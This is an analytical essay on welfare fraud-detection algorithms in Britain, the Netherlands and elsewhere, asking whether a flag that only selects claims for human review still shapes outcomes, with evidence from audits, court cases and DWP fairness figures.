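# Flag-only fraud detection in welfare: how flags come to determine outcomes

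## How a benefits agency gets from a flag to a decision

Welfare fraud detection is the search for benefit payments that are too high or that went to people not entitled to them. In many countries, benefits agencies now use software for part of this search. The software compares records or calculates a score, then flags claims that seem to need a check. A reviewer, whom agencies may call a caseworker, agent, handler or investigator, then examines each flagged claim. The reviewer can leave the payment alone, change it, stop it, or start a demand for repayment.

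Much of what agencies look for is error rather than fraud. People forget to report a pay rise or misread a form, and officials make mistakes too. In Britain the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays about 24.3 million people, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), and it spent £311.2 billion on benefits in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025 26* (2026). The minister Andrew Western put overpayments for that year at 3.2 per cent of spending, or £9.9 billion, in a statement on the site Parallel Parliament (2026). The department put fraud alone at 2.2 per cent in an answer to an MP that October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). So errors by claimants or officials accounted for roughly a third of the overpaid money.

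### One claim, from data to appeal

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Since 2022 DWP has run Targeted Case Review, a programme in which agents check Universal Credit claims that are already being paid. Auditors watched these agents at work in Newcastle for the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

Claimants supply the first data by declaring their earnings, savings, rent and who else lives in their home. Other bodies supply more, and Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, pieced together a list of these sources from 51 freedom of information requests. DWP has agreements with the tax authority for earnings and pensions, the Land Registry for property, the Student Loans Company (students cannot normally claim) and the Home Office for immigration status. A credit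 reference agency helps it look for undeclared partners.

Next, a program selects claims using simple rules about activity or circumstances that suggest a higher risk of error. It also selects some claims at random so that DWP can spot new kinds of error. The selected claims go to an agent, and the rest carry on as before.

A human agent then opens the claim, checks that it falls within the programme and looks for signs that the claimant has complex needs. A claimant who does may get a phone call first. Otherwise, claimants first learn of the review from a message in their online account asking for evidence, which they have two weeks to send. Agents can issue reminders and can pause a review for someone in hospital, but DWP may suspend the payments of a claimant who misses the deadline.

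The agent reads what arrives, prepares questions and interviews the claimant by telephone. An agent who suspects fraud passes the case to DWP's counter-fraud team. Otherwise the agent closes the review and arranges to correct any underpayment or overpayment. By January 2025 about 2,600 of the agents worked for a contractor, TP (formerly Teleperformance). These agents cannot rule on entitlement, so DWP staff take over any case that needs a decision.

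An overpayment becomes a debt, which DWP can recover from people on benefits or on a payroll. In clear-cut fraud cases, it can also offer a penalty of half the overpayment, up to £5,000, instead of prosecution. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 widens these powers. According to the National Audit Office's summary of the bill, DWP could take money without a court order from the bank account of someone who is on neither benefits nor a payroll.

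DWP uses a shorter version of the same sequence for advances, the loans that cover new claimants' weeks before their first payment. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the system, describes a model that gives each request a probability of fraud. Requests above a threshold go to a caseworker, and DWP holds the money until the caseworker responds. The caseworker sees no score and does not know that the model sent the case, so they cannot tell the claimant that a flag caused the delay. Claimants can appeal a refusal in the ordinary way, but DWP has no separate procedure for challenging the flag. DWP told a parliamentary committee in a letter that its staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years.

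Some agencies visit flagged people at home. In Rotterdam, whose system the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analyzed, some flagged people had to hand over bank statements and proof of address. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

### Matches, rules and learned scores

Flags come from three techniques, and an agency may use all of them at once.

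Data matching compares what the claimant told the agency with another body's records. If a claimant reports no property and the Land Registry lists a house under the same name, the program flags the difference. This kind of flag is specific enough for the claimant to answer, for example by explaining that the house belongs to a namesake or that the sale went through last month. A mismatch also doesn't show who made the mistake. DWP acknowledged this about its General Matching Service in a reply that Currie and Spring collected, which listed customer error and official error as possible causes.

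A hand-written rule flags claims that meet a condition officials regard as risky. A hypothetical rule might flag every self-employed claimant who has reported identical earnings for six months. Anyone who reads the rule can see why it flagged a claim and can think of innocent reasons why a claim might meet it.

Learned scores are harder to interpret. The agency takes past cases that investigators have examined, labels each one "fraud" or "no fraud", and has a program find the combinations of traits that went with the fraud label. In Rotterdam, that label covered unintended breaches of the rules as well as deliberate ones. The city's model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It had 500 decision trees, each a chain of up to nine questions about a person, and each tree corrected for the mistakes of the trees before it. The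 program added up the results and scaled them to a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked every benefit recipient by score and sent about the top 1,000 for investigation each year, on average.

A high score therefore means that a person resembles people in whose files earlier investigators found a breach. It is not an allegation about anything this person did. Because the labels are investigators' verdicts, the model is trained on any mistakes in them as if they were correct. DWP feeds the outcomes of its reviews back into the advances model in much the same way.

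In its October 2026 answer in the UK Parliament record, DWP denied using artificial intelligence or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That fits the procedure above, because Targeted Case Review has relied on rules and the advances model refers requests to caseworkers. But a program can still send a claim to an agent, who can then refer it to the fraud team. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that a month later the department was testing an AI model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

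### Why agencies select, and what a hit rate means

No agency has the staff to check everyone. In 2024-25 some 6,000 agents reviewed about 924,000 Universal Credit claims, each finishing roughly one a day. At that pace they would need 26 years to review every person DWP pays once. This is a crude estimate because it includes pensioners, whose State Pension goes wrong far less often. In *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), its fairness assessment of the model, DWP rejects doing nothing, which would leave public money to fraudsters. It also rejects demanding proof of everything from everyone before paying, which would be inefficient for DWP and add steps for every honest claimant. It had once required all claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment before getting an advance.

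Pressure to cut losses has the same effect. By 2025 the auditors had qualified their opinion on DWP's accounts for 37 years running because of fraud and error, meaning they did not approve the accounts without reservation, and they did so again in 2026. The government has granted DWP £6.7 billion for fraud and error work over nine years on the understanding that it will save money, and official forecasts already include the savings. The savings target for Targeted Case Review alone rose from £2 billion by 2026-27 to £13.6 billion by March 2030. To meet a target like that, managers need their checks to find fraud or error.

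The hit rate is the share of checks that find an error or fraud. The base rate is the share of all claims that contain either.

Suppose a benefits agency pays 100,000 people, and 5,000 of them have an error in their claim, a base rate of 5 per cent. Its staff can make 2,000 checks. If they pick claims at random, they should find errors in 5 per cent of them, or 100. If they use a model with a hit rate of 20 per cent, they find 400 errors and check 1,600 people whose claims have no errors.

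The model clearly does better than random selection, finding four times as many errors and flagging fewer people with correct claims (1,600 against 1,900). But four in five flags fall on correct claims, so a reviewer who took each flag as a sign of guilt would be wrong far more often than right. The model also misses 4,600 of the 5,000 errors.

The hit rate equals the base rate multiplied by the model's advantage over chance, so a smaller share of flags are correct when errors are rare. With 1,000 errors among the 100,000 and the same fourfold advantage, the hit rate drops to 4 per cent, and 1,920 of the 2,000 checks are on people with nothing wrong. The real models with published results have had less than a fourfold advantage. DWP found its advances model about three times as effective as a control sample of randomly chosen cases checked in the same way. Rotterdam found in its own evaluation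 that its model was only 50 per cent better than random selection. In the first version of the invented agency, DWP's model would find 300 errors and Rotterdam's would find 150.

The hit rate also depends on what reviewers record, which can be wrong. Suppose the invented agency's reviewers trust the model too much and wrongly record an error in 80 of the 1,600 clean cases. Their mistakes would raise the reported hit rate from 20 to 24 per cent and make the model look better.

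The hit rate also depends on what counts as an error. Targeted Case Review had a hit rate of 20 per cent in 2024-25, while DWP's random sample for its annual statistics found errors in 24 per cent of cases. DWP told the National Audit Office that the two exercises are hard to compare, because the random sample counts any discrepancy of 10p or more and the reviews are aimed at larger sums. DWP's equality analysis put the advantage of targeting at around 12 percentage points. About four in five reviewed claims, close to three-quarters of a million in one year, had no error recorded. Some of these claims had been selected at random.

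### The flag-only claim

Agencies defend these systems by arguing that they only mark cases for checking and that the mark does not affect what the reviewer decides. DWP says its "ultimate safeguard" is that "there is always a human intervention and decision".

Whether the sentence is true turns on four questions of fact:

- Does selection by itself change what happens to a person?
- Do reviewers judge a flagged case as freely as they would judge any other?
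- Who has to prove what once a flag exists?
- Does anybody find and correct the wrong flags?

A fifth question, a legal one, is whether a flag has a "material influence" on the decision, in the words of the EU's AI Act. Most of the evidence comes from the following systems.

| System | Country | Years | What it flagged | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefit risk model | Netherlands | 2013–2020 | Parents claiming childcare benefit | Tax authority dropped it after a national scandal |
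| SyRI (System Risk Indication) | Netherlands | 2014–2020 | People with anomalies in records pooled from several agencies | A Dutch court ruled it unlawful |
| Rotterdam risk score | Netherlands | 2017–2021 | The city's welfare recipients | City suspended it after finding bias that it could not remove |
| Universal Credit advances model | United Kingdom | Since 2022 | Requests for an advance | Still in use at the end of 2025 |
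| Targeted Case Review | United Kingdom | Since 2022 | Universal Credit claims in payment | Still running; DWP was testing an AI model for selection in November 2026 |
| Robodebt | Australia | 2015–2019 | Gaps between reported income and averaged tax records | Government abandoned it and refunded debts; a royal commission condemned it |
| MiDAS | United States (Michigan) | 2013–2015 | Unemployment claims with discrepancies | State stopped its automatic fraud findings |
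| Samagra Vedika | India (Telangana) | Since 2016 | Households whose linked records suggested that they did not qualify | Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck cancelled ration cards |

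## The view that a flag only selects and people decide

The legal charity Public Law Project warned in *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* that people could lose money "because a computer algorithm said 'no'". DWP answers that the software sends a request to an official, and only the official can refuse anybody. The Dutch State defended SyRI in much the same way. The argument has five premises, some stronger than others.

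### The argument, premise by premise

Few people dispute that DWP has to select which claims to check. In 2025-26 it overpaid 8.5 per cent of its Universal Credit spending but only 0.2 per cent of its State Pension spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), so spreading checks evenly would waste most of them. Universal Credit advances also show the danger of checking too little. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP faced a suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, in the first year and a half of online applications. By 2024-25 DWP estimated the loss at between nothing and £60 million a year. The model contributed little to that fall. DWP credits it with directly saving less than £5 million in three years and says its wider controls prevented far more. Caroline Selman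 of the Public Law Project doubts that so small a return makes the tool proportionate. The need to select claims is therefore a stronger reason for having some method of selection than for having this model.

The agencies also argue that selecting a case does not establish that anything is wrong with it. In a freedom of information reply that Currie and Spring collected, DWP wrote that the advances model marks requests as having "the potential for a high risk of incorrectness", after which a caseworker pays or asks for more information. DWP adds that the model scores requests and not people, that a refused applicant can ask again, and that a refusal does not end the underlying Universal Credit claim. However, "incorrectness" is a milder term than the model's design supports, since its output is a probability of fraud.

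The agencies' central premise is that an official examines each flagged case and decides it on all the available information. DWP repeats this more often than any other point, but its claim that an official "always" decides needs qualifying. DWP compares the processing times of flagged requests with those of requests "that are approved automatically", so a request that no fraud control flags can be approved without anyone looking at it. This is a decent rule for applicants, since software alone can approve a payment but cannot refuse one. It also means the score helps determine who needs an official's approval.

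On this view, the law requires an official to take part in the decision. Privacy International's *Shedding light on the DWP Part 2* cites the Data Protection Act 2018, which gave people a right not to face a significant decision made by automated means alone, unless the law required or authorised it. Parliament has since rewritten those rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Dutch State similarly argued that a SyRI report was not itself a decision, because an official had to examine the discrepancy in a person's records before any agency could act on it. A Dutch court still ruled SyRI unlawful in 2020.

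Lastly, the person can appeal against a refusal but not against the flag, presumably because DWP thinks a flag leaves nothing to challenge. An appeal depends on the evidence about the claim, whatever prompted the review. This protects someone whose claim a reviewer wrongly refuses, but not someone whom the model wrongly flags and a reviewer then clears, because they have no refusal to appeal against.

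Together, the premises imply that a reviewer would give the same answer to the same request, with the same documents, whether the model had flagged it or it had been picked at random. If so, the flag has not influenced the reviewer's judgement. This prediction does not cover whether the request would have been reviewed without the flag.

### How DWP hides the score

DWP has built a serious safeguard around that prediction. It keeps the scores from reviewers and mixes a random sample of low-scoring requests in with the flagged ones, so a reviewer inclined to defer to the computer would not know whether a request had scored high or low. Blind review is the most direct defence against automation bias.

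How well it works depends on the share of low-scoring requests in the pile. If there is one for every flagged request, a reviewer who guesses which requests were flagged will be right about half the time. If there is one for every nineteen flagged requests, a reviewer can assume every request was flagged and be right 95% of the time without seeing any scores.

DWP does not publish that share. It does describe the control sample against which it measures the model, which combines random samples of high-scoring and low-scoring requests "in equal proportions". A plain half-and-half sample could not produce DWP's results. If reviewers refuse a share *h* of high-scoring requests and a share *l* of low-scoring ones, the refusal rate in such a sample is (*h* + *l*)/2, and the model's advantage, *h* divided by that rate, is 2*h*/(*h* + *l*). This cannot exceed 2, even if every low-scoring request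 is sound, but DWP reports 2.9. So it probably weighted the sample back to the real mix of requests, or took the same fraction of each kind, in which case most of the sample was low-scoring. Either way, the sample does not show how many low-scoring requests a reviewer sees in a normal week, and DWP withholds how often and how widely it uses the model.

Blind review also works better for some flags than others. An agency can remove a score from a file and still leave the reviewer plenty to examine, but it can hardly remove a data match, because the match is what the reviewer has to examine. A reviewer who has to ask a claimant about a house in the Land Registry must know that the program found one. The same applies to SyRI's discrepancies.

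### The campaigners who went looking

The best support for DWP's account comes from people who set out to challenge it. The Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People made its campaign public in December 2021 with *Help us fight the DWP’s secret benefits algorithm* (2021), an appeal for money to take the department to court. The coalition believed that an algorithm was pushing disabled people into intrusive investigations that could last up to a year, and wrote that its members lived "in fear of the brown envelope". Nearly 600 pledges raised £15,635, and a formal legal letter followed in February 2022.

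The case ended on 2 May 2025 with an explanation from DWP but no judgment. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* sets out what the coalition's lawyers and campaigners learned. A human caseworker reviews every case. Caseworkers do not see the risk score, and they receive a randomised mix of high- and low-scoring cases. DWP told the campaigners that the score was "not used to inform or influence any other fraud and error activity". Foxglove concluded that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of the review.

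This conclusion deserves weight because Foxglove published it despite having every reason to want the opposite one. Foxglove was also careful to say that it had "not been able to prove" that the algorithm makes decisions about claims, and it qualified its conclusion with "to the best of our knowledge". It relied on DWP's answers and described no inspection of the software or test of caseworkers' decisions.

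Other accounts of the safeguard also come from DWP. Currie and Spring relied on its replies to information requests, in which it confirmed that caseworkers receive control cases without knowing it. The National Audit Office drew its description from DWP's documents. The consistency over several years is reassuring, since DWP would have had to mislead its auditors as well as its critics. But no outsider has published a check of how the blinding works for caseworkers, and DWP has not made one easy. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the department went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret. Trendall counted 17 withheld fields in DWP's public record of the model. DWP says the missing details would help fraudsters.

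It is also unclear whether the answer matched the complaint. The groups' legal letter named the General Matching Service, which does data matching, as Local Government Lawyer's *DWP faces legal action over use of algorithm* reported. The system the campaigners described in 2025 produces risk scores, and their description fits the advances model, the only machine-learning model that DWP had in full use. That model scores requests for a loan at the start of a claim, whereas brown envelopes and year-long investigations sound much more like checks on people already receiving benefits. If the campaigners received an account of the advances model, their conclusion may well be right about that model but leave the complaint about the matching service unresolved.

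The reasoning also has a gap. The coalition inferred that the score "can't influence the outcome of the caseworker's assessment" because caseworkers don't see it, which follows if the blinding works. Both groups then added that DWP's algorithm is not making decisions that lead to unfair targeting of disabled people. But targeting is about who gets assessed, and hiding the score from caseworkers doesn't show whether that selection is fair.

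### What the hidden score cannot reach

By then DWP had evidence about targeting from a fairness analysis of the advances model, which it ran in February 2024. It at first kept the analysis private because it thought publication would weaken the model as a control, but the Public Law Project obtained a redacted copy under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that DWP had found statistically significant disparities "for all the protected characteristics analysed", which included age, disability, marital status and nationality. The model referred some groups' requests more often than others' (referral disparity), and reviewers confirmed a larger share of some groups' referrals as fraudulent (outcome disparity). The redactions hid which age groups and nationalities fared worse, and whether disabled people did.

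DWP nevertheless saw no "immediate concerns of discrimination or unfair treatment", mainly because a human always makes the decision. After the findings became public, a spokesperson repeated that the tool "does not replace human judgement". Computer Weekly asked whether the department had looked at automation bias, which the analysis did not mention, but had received no reply by publication.

As an answer to a disparity in referrals, the human decision is beside the point. The chance that an applicant loses an advance by this route is a product:

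chance of refusal after a flag = chance of a flag × chance of refusal once flagged

Blind review protects the reviewer's judgement, which determines how likely a flagged request is to be refused. It does not affect how likely a request is to be flagged, because the model selects requests before the reviewer opens them.

In July 2025, after pressure from MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, DWP published an assessment with figures for both parts of the product, covering requests between April 2024 and March 2025. The final column below shows the two published figures multiplied together. In every column, 1 means the same chance as the comparison group.

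| Group | Compared with | Chance of a flag | Chance of refusal once flagged | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
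| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

(DWP also found that applicants aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to get a flag, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data and are an odd group, so it advised caution.)

The illness row supports Foxglove's conclusion more than anything in the campaign itself. People who reported an illness were much less likely to get a flag. DWP points out that an illness reported on a claim form is not the same as a disability in equality law, but the direction of the difference is clear enough. It is also the opposite of what DWP led people to expect in 2024, when it attributed possible disparities for disabled people to their higher payments.

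Applicants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged, but reviewers refused them far less often, so most of the extra flags were wrong. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as it would expect. The National Audit Office noted the burden on groups the model over-refers, who must find and send additional evidence even if their request is sound.

The results for nationality are harder to interpret. Once flagged, non-UK nationals were refused about as often as UK nationals. A properly working model would produce that result if fraud were more common among requests made in the name of non-UK nationals, and DWP notes that fraudsters lie about who they are. But DWP counts every refusal as a correct referral, so this measure is only as reliable as the reviewers' decisions. Reviewers do not see the score, but they do see the applicant's details. If they are quicker to doubt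 a foreign applicant, hiding the score does not prevent that, and their refusals make the model look accurate.

The gap in referrals existed even though the model reportedly leaves out nationality, presumably because other details in a claim correlate with it. IMA (2026), the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, was assured on a visit to DWP that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. There are no figures for race, sex or religion, because DWP analyses a characteristic only if it has data for at least 70 per cent of the people concerned, and too few flagged applicants had answered its optional equality questions. Amnesty International told MPs, in evidence Trendall quotes, that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

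DWP defends the selection by arguing that it places little burden on honest people. The median flagged request that a reviewer approved was paid one day later than an unflagged one, and the Universal Credit claim was not delayed. DWP judged the model "reasonable and proportionate" and promised to retrain it and test it again. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) gave MPs a follow-up on the model's effectiveness in July 2026.

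When the reviewer decides correctly, a flagged applicant with a sound request waits an extra day. Suppose that reviewers, perfectly blind and even-handed, wrongly refuse one in twenty of the sound requests they review. If two groups each make 10,000 sound requests, and the model flags 100 from one group and 227 from the other, the ratio DWP found for nationality, the reviewers will wrongly refuse 5 people in the first group and about 11 in the second, even though they treat everyone the same. The system pays unflagged applicants automatically, so they run no risk of a reviewer's mistake.

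Something similar happens to people who did break the rules. If two applicants leave the same bank account off their forms and the model flags only one, a blind reviewer will rightly refuse that applicant, while the other gets the money the same day. The agency can fairly reply that the refused applicant was not entitled to the money and cannot complain that someone else got away with it. That reply is weaker if the model mostly flags people from one group.

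DWP already collects data that could partly show whether the model flags each age and nationality group roughly in line with the fraud that reviewers find there. The control sample contains randomly selected requests that reviewers judged blind, and its refusal rates could be split by age and nationality, although the sample may be too small for fine divisions. In the 2025 assessment, DWP published only the overall comparison, the figure of 2.9.

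## The view that a flag decides in practice, and the view that it depends on the review

Critics of these systems generally accept that an official signs the decision, but they argue that the flag has already determined much of the outcome by then. It affects whose claim the official opens, what the official expects to find, who has to produce evidence and whether anyone notices a mistake. Auditors and some regulators think that whether a flag has these effects depends on how the agency runs the review.

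### The chain the critics describe

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) is about the model the Dutch tax authority used to score childcare benefit applications. The model only selected applications for review, and officials checked the high-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty still partly blames the model for a scandal in which the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

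According to Amnesty, the authority suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected its application, so even a family whose application had no errors went without payments until an official confirmed that it was correct.

Philip Alston, writing as an independent expert for the UN in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (2019), objected to selection more generally. He questioned whether a state should determine one person's rights from predictions about a group's behavior. He also sent a brief to the Dutch court hearing the challenge to SyRI, the system that pooled several agencies' records. Leijten, in *The Dutch SyRI Case*, quotes the brief's central claim that, since few welfare recipients commit fraud, they "have a right not to be singled out for disproportionately intrusive monitoring".

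The authorities had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019), the State's lawyer conceded at the hearing that they chose these areas because many residents received benefits, and that they usually had no specific evidence of more fraud there. (The center's digital welfare project had helped to prepare Alston's brief.) Alston also pointed out in his brief, as one of the people who worked on it recalled on OpenGlobalRights, that similar systems for catching tax fraud by better-off people had met fierce opposition and soon disappeared. A search confined to poor areas will find fraud only in those areas, however fairly officials treat each case.

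Critics also claim that a flag biases the review. The Dutch officials could not see what information had produced a high score, so they had a reason to be suspicious but nothing specific to test, which is arguably worse than having no score. Amnesty International adds that the authority had a financial motive to find fraud, because it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its detection methods. But that motive would bias reviews however the authority chose its cases, so it is weak evidence that flags themselves cause bias.

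The burden of proof also matters. Alston wrote that the digital welfare state had in many ways reversed "the burden of accountability", so that people must convince officials that they deserve support when the state ought to answer to them. He meant the whole system of online claims and conditions as well as fraud detection. Amnesty gives a narrower and harsher example, in which officials asked selected parents for more evidence and often did not answer when parents asked what was missing.

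Alston also argued that a government matching data will find inconsistencies to hold against people if it looks hard enough. A simple calculation supports this. SyRI's rules allowed a project to draw on 17 categories of data. If an honest person has a 1 per cent chance of an innocent discrepancy in each category, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one discrepancy is 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or about 16 per cent. A system that flagged every discrepancy would flag about one honest person in six, and each would have to explain the discrepancy.

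Finally, the critics say that mistakes go uncorrected because people cannot contest what they do not know about. The Hague District Court noted in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the SyRI rules did not require anyone to tell a person that the system had produced a risk report on them, and that the ministry could keep the report for two years. Parents in the childcare case could not find out how the model worked, and for years they could not find out that it existed.

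Amnesty attributes the harm to harsh laws, rigid officials and obstructed appeals as well as to the discriminatory practices it describes. The tax authority could have kept the model but continued to pay families during the review and told them which document it wanted. The case is therefore good evidence that an agency can attach severe consequences to a flag, but weaker evidence that flags have such consequences wherever agencies use them.

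### Green's case against the human safeguard

An agency might respond by improving the review. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that this will work. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts that call for human oversight, by which he means a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require the human contribution to be "meaningful".

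Green thinks that policies requiring human oversight all ask for something people cannot reliably do. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Officials with real discretion still suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output against other evidence. Police in London, for example, believed matches from a live facial recognition system three times as often as the matches were right. People also overrule algorithms when they shouldn't. Some American judges often departed from risk scores to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended releasing. Green found no text that defined "meaningful" oversight, and he cites experiments in which explaining an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

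Green also sees a contradiction in agencies adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then relying on the same staff to catch its errors. He finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a tool can improve decisions only by changing some of them.

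In welfare, too, an agency that credits its model with savings accepts that some people would have had a different outcome without it. The agency can still say that the model changes which claims get checked but not the standard for judging them. That position is coherent, but much narrower than saying that the flag has no effect on outcomes.

Green's second complaint is that the human safeguard gives tools unwarranted legitimacy and shifts the blame for their failures onto junior staff. Austria's employment service described its algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise, then told critics it was only a "second opinion" for staff to review. After a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy detectives, although the department's leaders had chosen to use the technology. DWP responded to its own fairness analysis by saying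 that a human always decides, which looks like the kind of reassurance Green criticises.

It is unclear how far Green's evidence applies to benefits reviewers. Most of the people in it saw the algorithm's output, whereas DWP hides its fraud score from caseworkers. Reviewers can also check a claim by asking for a bank statement, while a judge has no way to look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Green also cites an evaluation of a child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff had overruled many of its errors. He calls it an open empirical question how far better design could help, and mentions having people record a provisional judgement before they see the computer's. He would let an agency use an algorithm once it had published evidence that its proposed oversight works and won public approval.

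### How the agencies answer the critics

The Dutch State argued that a SyRI report was not a decision and that the software simply compared existing records. It also argued that people whom the system did not mark as a higher risk suffered no harm, because the system processed their data under pseudonyms and then deleted the data. If a report could not stop a benefit by itself, as the State said, SyRI lacked the worst feature of the childcare system, the automatic suspension. But the Hague District Court found that it could not check the State's description of the software, because the State had withheld the risk model.

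Agencies have a better answer on the burden of proof. Claimants have to support their claims whether or not a computer is involved, and they usually hold the documents. In DWP's Targeted Case Review, a claimant picked at random faces the same review as one picked by a rule. The duty to produce evidence therefore comes from the review, and the flag only affects who gets one. This answers Alston as long as the agency demands no more from flagged people than from those picked at random, and tells them what to send.

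They can also point out that officials without software still choose whom to check, perhaps from tip-offs or hunches, which have biases of their own. Green accepts there is evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. Alston accepts that fraud and error can involve very large sums, although he thinks governments often exaggerate them.

### The view that it depends on the review

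Green uses regulators' guidance, including that of the EU's former data protection working party and the UK Information Commissioner's Office, to set out three conditions for a review to be more than a formality. Reviewers need the competence and authority to overrule the algorithm, must understand how it reaches its results, and must weigh those results with everything else they know about the case. Time is a further condition, since five minutes is too short to weigh a whole file. On this view, a flag that decides cases in one office could be harmless in another with better review.

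The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, reached a conditional view by looking at the software. It reported in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) that most government algorithms were fairly simple, with tasks such as the initial selection of benefit applications. It found no fully self-learning algorithms that carried out policy without human intervention. Under the framework it developed for auditing algorithms, the likelihood and extent of harm depend on the sophistication of the technique, the quality and source of the data, and the effect on citizens.

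The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) then applied the framework and found that three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. One of the nine helped to award housing benefit. The software paid applications that clearly met the conditions, and an official reviewed and decided the rest. The auditors accepted that such an arrangement could work responsibly, but they faulted the department that ran it for weak IT controls. They also found that six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, and that the police did not check their crime forecasting system for bias.

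Those failings concern the quality of the flag and the agency's control over it. An agency could fix them all and still have reviewers who accept whatever the computer flags. Both the auditors' and the regulators' conditions are therefore necessary, and meeting one set does not show that an agency meets the other.

Measuring whether reviewers depart from flags is also harder than it looks. According to Green, some regulators' guidance would treat a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. That test suits a tool that recommends a decision, but it can mislead for fraud flags, which are mostly wrong even when they are useful. In the invented agency described earlier, reviewers check 2,000 flagged claims, find 400 real errors and wrongly record another 80. They clear the other 1,520 claims, or 76 per cent, and so appear very independent, yet one in six of their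 480 findings is false. To learn whether the flag caused those 80 mistakes, the agency would have to give the same files to reviewers who did not know about the flag.

Agencies rarely reject the conditional view outright. They tend to say that they meet the conditions or soon will. After the 2022 audit, the Dutch minister responsible for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The auditors also gave agencies an argument against switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

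Agencies resist disclosure more firmly. At the SyRI hearing, the State's lawyer recalled an earlier project that used water consumption to find people who falsely claimed to live alone. The lawyer said claimants who knew about that indicator might leave their taps running. Some people in the courtroom snickered, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice reported, but the general worry about gaming is reasonable and justifies hiding the indicators. It is a poor reason for hiding how often reviewers clear flagged claims or how often appeals succeed, since fraudsters can't learn what to avoid from either figure.

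Critics object that hardly anybody checks the conditions. By October 2024 the Court of Audit had counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The government had not properly assessed the dangers of around half of them, and only 5 per cent appeared in the public register. Many of these systems did jobs other than detecting fraud, so the figures are weak evidence about benefits in particular. But if agencies may use a flag on condition that the review is sound, the condition has no effect when nobody examines the review.

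### Where the sides part

Part of this disagreement is about fairness, which measurement cannot settle. Alston could accept that SyRI's flags were accurate and still object to a government that searches poor districts and leaves rich ones alone. The rest is about facts, and the table below lists what an investigator could measure and the results to expect under each view.

| Disputed point | What to measure | If the flag only selects | If the flag decides in practice |
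|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of selection | Delays and suspended payments among flagged people with sound claims, against similar people without a flag | Small and brief | Serious, and before any decision |
| The reviewer's judgement | Decisions on identical files, with the flag visible to some reviewers and hidden from others | The same | Harsher where the flag is visible |
| The burden of proof | What happens to the money when nobody can establish the facts | The agency keeps paying and claims no debt | The person loses the money or owes the debt |
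| Correction | An independent recheck of a random sample of adverse decisions, against the number that the agency has reversed | Few mistakes, mostly reversed | Many mistakes, mostly still standing |

If the conditional view is right, the answers should vary between agencies and improve within an agency that gives reviewers more time, fuller information or more authority. Green would expect the improvement to be small. A before-and-after comparison could distinguish the two views, provided the agency measured the reviewers' mistakes as well as their output.

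The view that a flag's influence depends on the review is harder to refute than its rivals. One system whose flags bias its reviewers would refute the claim that flags never influence decisions, and one system whose flags don't would refute the claim that they always do. The conditional view is compatible with both results unless its supporters say in advance which conditions matter and how much difference each should make.

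## Does being selected change a person's outcome by itself?

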